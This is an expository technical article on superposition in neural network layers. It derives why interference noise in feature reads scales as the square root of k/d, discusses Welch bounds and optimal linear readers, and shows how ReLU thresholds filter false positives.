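# Feature benefit and interference noise when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

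## Storing features as directions in a layer of fixed width

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, and the numbers it produces for a given input are its activations. A list of d numbers is a vector, a point in a space of d dimensions. The network's designers choose d, the width of the layer, before training, and it stays the same for every input.

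Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute, describe the contents of such a vector as features. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network stores, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, so it exists whether or not any model stores it.

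Deciding which functions of the input count as features is harder. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers counting all of them, but then "cat plus car" would be as much a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that humans understand would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had found before any chemist. The paper tentatively defines features as properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron (a single coordinate of a layer), and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

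### Directions and the residual stream

The working assumption in this field is that a network gives each feature a direction in the d-dimensional space. If feature i has value $x_i$ and direction $w_i$, a vector of length 1, then the stored vector h is a weighted sum:

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_m w_m$$

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a text in French that mentions a dog moves h along both the French direction and the dog direction, and features with value zero contribute nothing. An early sign of this came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

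The stored vector is a linear function of the feature values, but the features themselves are usually complicated functions of the text that earlier layers compute. Elhage and colleagues argue that storing features as directions suits neural networks, because a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs and can therefore pick out a direction in a single step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists exceptions, including quantities that language models store along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions. How common these exceptions are is unknown.

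The fixed-width vector of most interest in a transformer, the design behind current language models, is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each, which starts as the token's embedding. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are blocks of neurons, process each position separately. Both read from the stream through a linear projection and write to it by adding a vector of the same width. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have written.

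An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are about 100 upstream neurons for every dimension. A larger model does not always have a wider stream. Among the three models in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), a Llama variant with 8 billion parameters has a width of 4,096, while a GPT-OSS variant with 21 billion has a width of 2,880.

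Some recent designs keep several residual streams side by side. DeepSeek-AI's *mHC* (2025) is one such design, and the language model in *Motif 3* (2026) has four streams. These models still collapse the streams into a single input vector for each layer, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) explains, so each layer's input still has a fixed width.

### The quantities, and why directions must overlap

Five quantities recur throughout the theory. The example values below are invented, for scale.

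| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of features that have a direction in the layer | 40,000 |
| d | Width: number of dimensions of the stored vector | 4,000 |
| p | Activation probability: chance that a given feature is nonzero on an input | 0.001 |
| k | Number of features that are nonzero (active) on one input | 40 on average |
| $I_i$ | Importance: weight that an error on feature i carries in the loss | 1 for each feature |

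If all features share the same p, then k averages p times m. A feature with a small p is sparse, and much of what a language model might store seems to be of this kind: most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, to take an example from Elhage and colleagues. (Letters vary between papers. Theirs has n for the number of features and m for the width.)

The overlap of two directions is their inner product, computed by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

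Two directions in a plane can have zero overlap, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. If a third feature is stored at an angle θ from the horizontal, its overlaps with those two are cos θ and sin θ. The squares of these overlaps add up to 1, so no angle makes both zero; at 45°, for instance, both are 0.71. Spacing all three directions evenly at 120° gives every pair an overlap of −½, which is smaller in magnitude but still not zero. In d dimensions, at most d directions can all be orthogonal to one another, so when a layer stores m > d features, at least one pair must overlap.

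However, many more directions fit in a wide layer than in a plane if small overlaps are acceptable. The number grows exponentially with d, so a layer could plausibly hold many more features than it has dimensions.

### Reading a feature back

A later unit, such as an MLP neuron, gets at the stored vector by multiplying each coordinate by a weight and summing. Its weights themselves form a vector $r_i$, the reader for feature i, and the number that results is the read. Substituting the sum for h splits the read in two:

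$$r_i \cdot h \;=\; \underbrace{(r_i \cdot w_i)\,x_i}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (r_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j}_{\text{interference}}$$

The signal is the feature's own value, scaled by how well the readout direction lines up with the feature's direction. Interference, or crosstalk, is the contribution from all other features. Shi and colleagues add a term for anything in the vector that doesn't come from a listed feature.

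An inactive feature has $x_j = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum, so the noise on a given input comes only from the k active features, not from all m. For random directions, its typical size is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.1 with the example values above. This estimate follows from the exact law in *The Ball and the Box* (2026). Interference can raise or lower the read, depending on its sign. The word "noise" fits best when features occur independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that interference can reinforce the signal when features tend to appear together.

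The formula allows any choice of reader. A tied reader reuses the feature's own direction, $r_i = w_i$, so the signal comes through at full strength and the interference depends on the overlaps between feature directions. An untied reader has its own weights, as in a transformer, where one layer's output weights set the direction and another layer's input weights read it.

The difference matters because an untied reader can avoid interference from overlapping directions. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions are not orthogonal. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives an overlap of 0.6. A tied reader for "cat" would give 0.6 for a happy text with no cat in it. The untied reader (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and (0, 1.25) does the reverse. The features' directions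 can therefore be close together, as long as each feature's reader has little overlap with the other features' directions.

This freedom has limits. Both untied readers in the example have length 1.25, so they also amplify whatever else the vector contains. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which a feature's reader is nearly orthogonal to the feature's direction. But they prove that each reader must lie close to its feature's direction if all readers and directions have length close to 1 and the reads are accurate. When m exceeds d, no set of linear readers can remove all interference for features that vary independently, because m perfect reads would require m independent numbers and the stored vector contains only d.

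### ReLU, bias and the loss

So far the reads are purely linear. Most networks follow the weighted sum with a nonlinear function, and the simplest common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Before it comes a bias $b_i$, a constant that training adjusts. With both in place, the estimate of feature i is

$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

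A negative bias acts as a threshold: any read smaller than the size of the bias becomes zero.

The three directions at 120° show what ReLU can do by itself. The table assumes tied readers, zero bias and a value of 1 for each active feature.

| Active features | Reads of features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
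| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so two dimensions can store three features without error. When two features are active, each halves the other's readout. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the stored vector is the same as for an empty input, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

When five unit vectors are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and ReLU does not remove the resulting interference because it is positive. A bias of −0.31 removes it when only one feature is active, but also lowers that feature's readout from 1 to 0.69.

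To say whether one arrangement is better than another requires a measure of error. Elhage and colleagues use the squared error on each feature, weighted by importance, and add it up over all features and all inputs x:

$$L = \sum_{x} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

The toy model compresses m feature values into d dimensions, then estimates them using tied readers, a bias and a ReLU. The data are synthetic, so the experimenters know the true feature values and can check every read. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A real language model is trained to predict the next token and isn't given true feature values. In the toy model, a feature's importance stands in for how much an error in that feature would worsen those predictions.

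### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, along overlapping directions, in a way that still allows the features to be read back. Prieto and colleagues define separate tests for overlap and recovery. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other feature's direction, and a single decoding rule must recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. A thousand directions in a plane would pass the overlap test, but they would not count as superposition if the feature values could not be recovered.

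Superposition often produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, and it was first proposed as an explanation for them. But such neurons can also arise without superposition. For example, if two features are stored along the two axes of a plane, each neuron carries one of them. Rotating both directions by 45° changes the neurons' activations to $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still orthogonal, so tied readers along them return $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, with no interference.

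The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights that read from and write to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so single coordinates reveal little about superposition. The neurons inside an MLP layer are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which favors aligning features with individual neurons. Even so, Shi and colleagues describe models wide enough to give every feature its own dimension in which random starting weights and the training procedure leave several features on one neuron. Evidence for superposition therefore has to come from the features' directions and from how well the features can be read back.

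Other researchers had speculated about the idea before 2022, and compressed sensing had long dealt with recovering sparse signals from too few measurements. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the idea in small trained networks and contributed the framing that later work has adopted, a trade-off between feature benefit and interference. Feature benefit is the fall in loss from representing a feature, before counting any interference. The interference that the feature's direction causes adds to the loss.

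The three directions at 120° show both feature benefit and interference, if every feature has an importance of 1. If the layer instead drops feature 3, outputs zero for it and gives the other two features orthogonal directions, the loss is 1 whenever feature 3 is active. If the layer keeps all three, the loss is zero when only one feature is active, ½ when two are active and 3 when all three are. The remaining question is when the benefit of adding a direction outweighs the interference it causes.

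## Why interference grows as the square root of k/d

The √(k/d) estimate of the interference in a read applies when the readers are tied, the layer's m feature directions are random, and k features are active, each with value 1. It follows from how much two random directions overlap and how overlaps of random sign add up.

### The overlap of two random directions

Let u and v be independent random unit vectors in d dimensions. The vectors v and −v are equally likely, so the overlap u·v has mean 0. To find its variance, rotate the axes until u lies along the first one. The overlap is then the first coordinate of v. Because v has length 1, its coordinates satisfy

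$$v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_d^2 = 1$$

All d terms have the same average, since v is equally likely to point in any direction. That average must be 1/d, so

$$\mathbb{E}[u \cdot v] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u \cdot v) = \frac{1}{d}$$

The typical overlap is the standard deviation, 1/√d. In a layer of width 4,096 it is 1/64, or about 0.016, so two random directions are typically within about one degree of a right angle.

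The squared overlap follows a beta distribution with parameters ½ and (d − 1)/2. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic activations with known features, uses this result. At widths in the hundreds or thousands, the overlap itself is very nearly normal, with standard deviation 1/√d.

### Adding up the contributions of k features

For an inactive feature i with a tied reader, the whole read is interference:

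$$r_i \cdot h = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j$$

Its variance is the average of its square. Squaring the sum produces one squared term for each active feature, with average $x_j^2/d$, and a cross term for each pair of active features. A cross term contains the product of two overlaps, $(w_i \cdot w_j)(w_i \cdot w_l)$. Since $w_j$ and $w_l$ are independent, this product is positive as often as it is negative, and it averages zero. Only the squared terms remain:

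$$\text{noise} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j\ \text{active}} x_j^2} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} \quad \text{if every active feature has value 1}$$

The contributions have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and their total grows in proportion to √k, like the distance covered by a random walk. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about k/√d. Reading an active feature gives its own signal of 1 plus the same kind of noise from the other k − 1 active features.

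| Width d | Active features | Sum of squared values | Noise in a read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 50 of value 1 | 50 | 0.110 |
| 768 | 50 of value 1 | 50 | 0.255 |
| 4,096 | 200 of value 1 | 200 | 0.221 |
| 4,096 | 49 of value 1 and one of value 10 | 149 | 0.191 |

In the first row, reads of inactive features scatter around 0 and reads of active features around 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. At 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the same 50 features produce more than twice as much noise. Halving the noise requires four times the width or a quarter as many active features. In the last row, where the values are unequal, one strong feature contributes twice as much variance as the other 49 together because the variance depends on the squares of the values.

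Inactive features add no interference, so m does not appear in the formula. If a layer of width 4,096 with 50 active features stores 10,000 more features, each active with probability 0.001, k rises by 10 on average and the noise rises from 0.110 to 0.121.

So far the randomness has come from the directions. In a trained network the directions are fixed, and what changes from one input to the next is the set of active features. The rule survives this change. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, start from a fixed set of unit directions and let each feature take the value 1 independently with probability p. Over many inputs, the interference in the read of feature i then has variance

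$$p(1-p)\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

If the squared overlaps average about 1/d, their sum is about m/d and the variance is about pm/d, which is k/d again. The interference also has a mean, p times the sum of the overlaps, which may not be zero for a fixed set of directions. A bias can subtract this mean because it is the same on every input. The most important assumption is that features occur independently. If they tend to occur together, the noise may not grow as √k.

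### Rescaling the stored vector

Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. This changes the size of the noise but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio as it was. The k active directions are nearly orthogonal, so by Pythagoras's theorem the stored vector has a length of about √k. Dividing it by that length shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor:

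$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k/d}} = \frac{1/\sqrt{k}}{1/\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

With d = 4,096 and k = 50, the vector's length is about 7.1. Rescaling it to length 1 reduces the signal from 1 to 0.141 and the noise from 0.110 to 0.016, which leaves their ratio at 9.05. After rescaling, the noise no longer depends on k, but the signal weakens as more features become active.

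For the same reason, multiplying every feature's value by a common factor doesn't make any of them easier to read. Linsefors points out in *Some costs of superposition*, an Alignment Forum post, that the size of one unit of activation is irrelevant as long as all features share it. Raising the value of a single feature makes that feature easier to read and all the others harder.

### The exact distribution of the reads

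The rule √(k/d) gives only a standard deviation. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, derive the exact joint distribution of all m reads on one input. In their model, every coordinate of every direction is an independent normal variable with variance 1/d, which makes each direction's length close to 1. Exactly k features, picked uniformly at random, have the value 1, and the readers are tied. The reads then have the distribution

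$$\text{active feature } i:\ \ q + \sigma\,(z_i - \bar z) \qquad\quad \text{inactive feature } j:\ \ \sigma\, z_j \qquad\quad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{kq}{d}}$$

The terms have the following meanings.

- **q** is the squared length of the stored vector divided by k. Its distribution is a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom, divided by d, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is √(2/d), or 0.022 at width 4,096. It is the signal in every active read, and all reads on the same input share it.
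- **σ** is the noise scale. Since q is close to 1, σ is close to √(k/d).
- **The z values** are independent standard normal variables, one for each feature. They supply the randomness of the individual reads.
- **z̄** is the average of the k values of z that belong to active features.

An inactive feature's direction is independent of the stored vector h, so its projection onto h is normal with variance kq/d, the squared length of h divided by d. The active directions sum to h, so they are not independent of it. Each is h/k plus a remainder, and the k remainders sum to zero. Projecting h/k onto h gives q, and projecting the remainder gives the noise term. Subtracting z̄ makes the noise terms sum to zero, as the remainders do, so the active reads on any input average exactly q.

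Under this distribution, an active read has mean 1 and variance (k + 1)/d, compared with (k − 1)/d in the simple argument above. The extra 2/d comes from the lengths of the normal directions, which vary slightly here but were fixed at 1 in the simple argument. With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.112 here and 0.109 in the simple argument.

The theorem holds exactly at every width and every number of features. It also makes it possible to simulate layers far too large to build, because the reads can be computed from q and the z values without generating any directions. Li and colleagues used it to simulate layers with 1,024 active features out of as many as 1,024⁶⁴. The theorem assumes that the directions are normal and that the active set is independent of them. Training does not guarantee either condition, and Li and colleagues leave open whether their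 results on getting every output right at once extend to learned and correlated directions.

### Typical overlap, largest overlap and worst case

With many directions, some pairs overlap far more than 1/√d. The largest of m normal values lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations from the mean, so the closest neighbour of a given direction has an overlap of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

The whole layer has about m²/2 pairs, and the largest overlap among them is higher by another factor of √2. The table compares these quantities for m = 40,000, d = 4,096 and k = 50.

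| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap of two directions | 1/√d | 0.016 |
| One direction's largest overlap with any other | √(2 ln m / d) | 0.07 |
| Largest overlap among all pairs | √(4 ln m / d) | 0.10 |
| Typical interference from k active features | √(k/d) | 0.11 |
| k times one direction's largest overlap | k√(2 ln m / d) | 3.6 |

The last value is an upper limit that inputs don't reach, because 50 different features would all have to overlap the reader as much as its closest neighbour does. If an adversary activated the 50 features that overlap most with one reader, the interference would be about 2.6, which is still more than twenty times the typical noise and well above a signal of 1. Li and colleagues point out that interference grows linearly in k, rather than as √k, when someone who knows the directions chooses the active features. A guarantee for every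 possible input therefore has to allow for much more interference than a guarantee for most inputs.

The largest overlap grows slowly with the number of features. A LessWrong post, *How much superposition is there*, compares 10 trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions with 100,000 in 768. A direction's largest overlap with any other is about 0.08 in the larger set and 0.16 in the smaller one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate 0.15 for their benchmark, which has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The shortcut formula in their appendix, √(ln m / d), lacks a factor of 2 inside the square root and would give 0.11, but their calculations use the exact distribution, which is correct.

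A discussion below Linsefors's post shows how easily the typical overlap is confused with the largest. The post takes the "typical noise" that one active feature causes in the read of another to be √(8 ln m / d), an expression from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is about fitting many points into few dimensions while nearly preserving all distances between them. The post then multiplies by √k, correctly treating the sum as a random walk, and concludes that the signal exceeds the noise only if k is below d/(8 ln m).

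One commenter objected that the typical overlap of two random unit vectors is 1/√d, without the logarithm, so the condition should be k < d. Another tried the formula on 100 features in 100 dimensions and found that it allows only 2.7 active features, although 100 orthogonal directions would let all 100 be active without interference. Linsefors agreed that the lemma describes a worst case, and that treating this as the same order of magnitude as the typical case was probably wrong for large m. With 40,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, using the worst-case overlap inflates the noise by a factor of 9. For 50 active features, it gives a noise of 1.02, enough to obscure the signal, instead of the correct 0.11.

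The condition k < d applies to a single read. The logarithm enters when all of a layer's reads have to be right on the same input. With 40,000 reads, the relevant noise is the largest of 40,000 values, which is again about √(2 ln m) standard deviations from the mean. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that thresholded reads can, with high probability, identify exactly the active features when k is well below d/log m and the directions are well spread. Linsefors's limit on k has this form, even though the argument for it was based on a confusion between two kinds of overlap.

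### Whether a better arrangement reduces the noise

Random directions are chosen independently, so it seems that a layer should be able to reduce interference by spacing its directions carefully. Lloyd Welch worked out how much this can help in 1974, while studying communication signals that must be distinguishable from one another. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) gives a proof that uses only the rank and trace of a matrix.

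The Gram matrix G of the directions is the m × m table of all their overlaps, with $w_i \cdot w_j$ in row i and column j.

1. Every direction has length 1, so every diagonal entry is 1 and the trace (the sum of the diagonal) is m. The trace of a matrix is also the sum of its eigenvalues.
2. The directions lie in d dimensions, so G has rank at most d. At most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero, and none is negative.
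3. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Among d numbers with sum m, the sum of squares is smallest when all of them equal m/d, and it is then m²/d.
4. The diagonal entries account for m of this total. Subtracting them leaves the overlaps between different directions.

The result is

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{m^2}{d} - m \;=\; \frac{m(m-d)}{d}$$

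Dividing by the number of entries, m(m − 1), gives a lower limit for the mean squared overlap:

$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{d}\left(1 - \frac{d}{m}\right)$$

The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this, since a maximum cannot be smaller than an average.

For random directions, the mean squared overlap is 1/d. The best possible arrangement therefore lowers the interference variance by a fraction of about d/m compared with random directions, which is small when m is much larger than d. The table gives the resulting noise for 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions.

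| Features per dimension (m/d) | Lowest mean squared overlap, relative to random | Lowest noise | Noise with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.078 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

Careful spacing reduces noise most when a layer has only slightly more features than dimensions. At ten features per dimension, it removes about 5% of the noise.

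Equality holds exactly when all d eigenvalues are the same, which makes the directions a tight frame. In a tight frame of m unit vectors, the squared overlaps of any unit vector with the m directions add up to m/d. Each feature direction has an overlap of 1 with itself, which leaves m/d − 1 for its squared overlaps with the rest, so every feature has the same total interference. The three directions at 120° form a tight frame, and each direction's squared overlaps with the other two add up to ¼ + ¼ = ½. The five evenly spaced directions in a plane also form one. Their overlaps are unequal, 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the others, but the mean square is 0.375, which is the lower limit.

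The Welch bound weights all pairs of features equally and does not depend on the signs of their overlaps. A network could still reduce interference on actual inputs without changing the total over all pairs, for instance by placing large overlaps between features that never occur together.

Individual pairs can also overlap heavily when the average overlap is low. Suppose a layer places m/d features on each of d orthogonal axes. Features on different axes then have an overlap of 0, and features on the same axis have an overlap of 1. This is also a tight frame and meets the bound exactly, but no reader could distinguish two features that share an axis. Equiangular tight frames are the opposite extreme, because all their overlaps have the same magnitude. Only these frames have a largest overlap as low as the Welch bound allows. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use one with 50 directions in 25 dimensions,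 where every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. If the 50 directions were random, a direction's overlap with its closest neighbour would typically be about 0.5. The frame therefore cuts the largest overlap by more than a factor of three, but it cuts the typical overlap only from 0.20 to 0.14. Equiangular tight frames exist only for certain combinations of m and d.

This example conflicts with the claim in *How much superposition is there* that the best placement barely improves on random directions, even for the largest overlap. The post bases this claim on an estimate of how many caps, each centered on a direction, fit on the surface of a sphere. This heuristic can be badly off for moderate m. The question is less settled for very large m. Datta and colleagues derive a family of Welch bounds, some of which become stronger than the first when m is much larger than d². For 10 trillion directions in 8,192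 dimensions, the strongest of these bounds puts the largest overlap at 0.015 or more, while random directions reach about 0.08. The bounds therefore allow an arrangement whose largest overlap is less than a fifth as large as that of random directions, but they don't prove that one exists. The √(k/d) rule is unaffected because it depends on the average squared overlap.

### What better linear readers can achieve

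The readers need not be tied, but *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that untying them does not lower the limit on average interference, provided that each reader returns its own feature at full strength, so that $r_i \cdot w_i = 1$. The proof replaces the Gram matrix with the matrix of all products $r_i \cdot w_j$, which also has ones on the diagonal and a rank of at most d. A general inequality between trace, rank and the sum of squared entries then gives m(m − d)/d again.

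The condition on signal strength is necessary, as Borobia and colleagues illustrate with the three directions at 120°. Scaling down the three tied readers so that they return 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 of their features' values reduces every interference coefficient to 1/20 or less, below the Welch limit of ½. But scaling each reader back to full strength makes every coefficient ½ in magnitude again, so only the ratio of interference to signal is meaningful.

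An untied reader can compensate for the slight unevenness of random directions. To get the full-strength reader with the least interference for a given set of directions, multiply the feature's direction by the inverse of the matrix $\sum_j w_j w_j^\top$, which measures how crowded each part of the space is, and rescale the result. Borobia and colleagues applied these optimal readers to seven random sets of directions, with between 4.5 and 85.3 features per dimension. The mean squared interference coefficient was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the lower limit. Random directions with the best linear readers are thus as good as a perfect tight frame with tied readers. Being close to the limit is therefore no sign that training has found an efficient arrangement. Dictionaries of directions extracted from trained language models lie further above the limit than random ones do.

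Shi and colleagues compare linear readers by a different measure, the squared error between each feature's value and its read, summed over all features. The readers may return less than the full signal. The features are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and nothing else contributes to the stored vector.

With tied readers and unit directions, the signal comes through exactly, so the error consists entirely of interference. The expected total is the sum of the squared overlaps, which is at least m(m − d)/d by the Welch bound. For untied readers, the argument is that perfect reads would turn the table of products $r_i \cdot w_j$ into the m × m identity matrix, whose rank is m. The actual table has rank at most d, and the closest that a matrix of rank d can come to the identity leaves a squared error of m − d. In a tight frame of unit vectors, both limits hold with equality, and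 the tied error is m/d times the untied one. (One line of the survey prints the tied value without its factor of m, but the ratio given alongside it agrees with the full expression.)

| Method | Total squared error | For m = 40,000 and d = 4,096 | Per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the stored vector and output 0 for every feature | m | 40,000 | 1 |
| Tied readers, tight frame | m(m − d)/d | 350,625 | 8.77 |
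| Best untied readers | m − d | 35,904 | 0.90 |
| Give d features a dimension each and output 0 for the rest | m − d | 35,904 | 0.90 |

The tied readers do much worse than always outputting 0. They do worse whenever m is more than twice d, because the noise variance in each read is then larger than the variance of the feature. The untied readers do almost ten times better, but in a tight frame they improve only by scaling down their output. The best untied reader is the tied reader multiplied by d/m. With these numbers, it returns about 10% of the signal and 10% of the interference, so the signal-to-noise ratio is unchanged.

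The last two rows have the same error. For a linear reader judged by total squared error, storing 40,000 equally important features in superposition is no better than storing 4,096 of them cleanly and discarding the others. Sparsity doesn't change this. If the features are 0 or 1 and active with probability p, each has a variance of p(1 − p), and every entry in the table shrinks by this factor once a constant offset accounts for the means. With 50 features active on average, the totals become about 50, 438, 45 and 45, in the same order.

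Sparsity also keeps the tied readers' noise low, at about 0.105 per read, and the two results are compatible. An active feature's read is about 1, well above the noise. But nearly 40,000 features are inactive on any one input, and a linear reader outputs a small error for each. Together, these errors outweigh the benefit of reading the 50 active features well.

In a post about mean squared error in toy models, Linda and Phil report that Linda tried to produce superposition with this loss and failed. They argue that the loss does not favour storing features in superposition, and they recommend using a different one. The table supports their argument for linear readers. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and also found that the choice of loss matters. With squared error, the learned directions had between 18.6 and 32.3 times the lowest possible mean squared interference, even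 with optimal readers. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, they had 1.0002 times the lowest possible interference.

However, this argument does not hold for squared error in general. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues learned superposition from squared error, but its reads were nonlinear. A bias and a ReLU can set the small reads of inactive features to zero, so that they add nothing to the loss.

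## How thresholds and biases filter the noise

A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove nearly all the interference on inactive features, as long as the noise leaves a gap between their reads and those of active features. The best threshold depends on the size of the noise and the ratio of inactive to active features.

### One reader as a detector

Suppose a reader only has to detect whether its feature is active, and every active feature has the value 1. Under the read law for random directions, the read is approximately normal, with mean 0 if the feature is inactive and mean 1 if it is active, and a standard deviation of about σ = √(k/d) in both cases. The reader outputs 1 if the read exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.

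A false positive occurs when interference lifts the read of an inactive feature above θ. A false negative, or miss, occurs when interference pushes the read of an active feature below θ. If Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, the error rates are

$$\text{false-positive rate} = Q\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{false-negative rate} = Q\!\left(\frac{1-\theta}{\sigma}\right)$$

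Q falls from about 0.001 at t = 3 to 0.0000003 at t = 5, so a small shift in the threshold can change an error rate by a large factor.

At θ = ½ the two rates are equal, but the numbers of errors are not. For every active feature there are (1 − p)/p inactive ones, each with its own chance of a false positive. The expected number of errors per feature is

$$(1-p)\,Q\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\sigma}\right) + p\,Q\!\left(\frac{1-\theta}{\sigma}\right)$$

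Raising θ slightly reduces the first term and increases the second. At the minimum these two changes cancel, which happens where the bell curves for inactive and active reads, weighted by 1 − p and p, have the same height:

$$(1-p)\,e^{-\theta^2/2\sigma^2} = p\,e^{-(1-\theta)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Taking logarithms gives θ² − (1 − θ)² = 2σ² ln((1 − p)/p). The left side simplifies to 2θ − 1, so the best threshold is

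$$\theta^* = \frac12 + \frac{k}{d}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The threshold is ½ only if a feature is active half the time. For sparse features the logarithm is positive, so the threshold rises by an amount proportional to the noise variance k/d. If a false positive is c times as bad as a miss, ln c is added to the other logarithm.

### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

In a layer of width 4,096 that stores a million features, with 50 active on each input, the noise is 0.110, as before, and p is 0.00005. The formula then gives θ* = 0.621.

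| Threshold | False positives per input | Misses per input | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.0002 | 3.0 |
| 0.621 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

With the threshold at the midpoint, only three in a million inactive reads cross it, yet about 95% of inputs have at least one false positive. Raising the threshold to 0.621 cuts the number of errors by a factor of about 120. A threshold of 0.65 is too high if false positives and misses are equally bad, but it is best if a false positive is about 11 times as bad as a miss.

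### Getting every read right at once

A single threshold can separate all active features from all inactive ones only if the smallest active read exceeds the largest inactive read. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, states this condition using the smallest value an active feature can take. That value minus the worst interference on an active feature must exceed the largest inactive read.

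With all active values equal to 1, this condition leads directly to a width. The largest of m − k inactive reads is roughly σ√(2 ln(m − k)), and the smallest of k active reads is roughly 1 − σ√(2 ln k). A threshold fits between them if

$$d > k\left(\sqrt{2\ln(m-k)} + \sqrt{2\ln k}\right)^2$$

Li and colleagues prove that this is the exact dividing line in the limit of large k and m/k. Above it, a suitable shared threshold makes every read correct with probability approaching 1. Below it, tied readers fail with any shared threshold. Choosing a different reader and threshold for each feature, using only that feature's own direction, doesn't help, because the expected number of errors still grows without limit.

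A midpoint threshold needs more width. It must keep the largest inactive read below ½, which requires

$$d > 8k\ln(m-k)$$

For the million-feature layer, the first formula gives about 3,200 dimensions and the second about 5,500. The actual width of 4,096 lies between them, which agrees with the table. The formulas are limits, however, and at a width of 3,243, the exact value of the first formula, the best threshold still leaves about 0.2 errors per input.

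Li and colleagues also give a simple rule that sets the threshold halfway between the level that, on average, one inactive read exceeds and the level that, on average, one active read falls below. In the example these levels are 0.525 and 0.773, so the threshold is 0.649. This is higher than θ* because the rule leaves equal room on both sides instead of minimising the number of errors.

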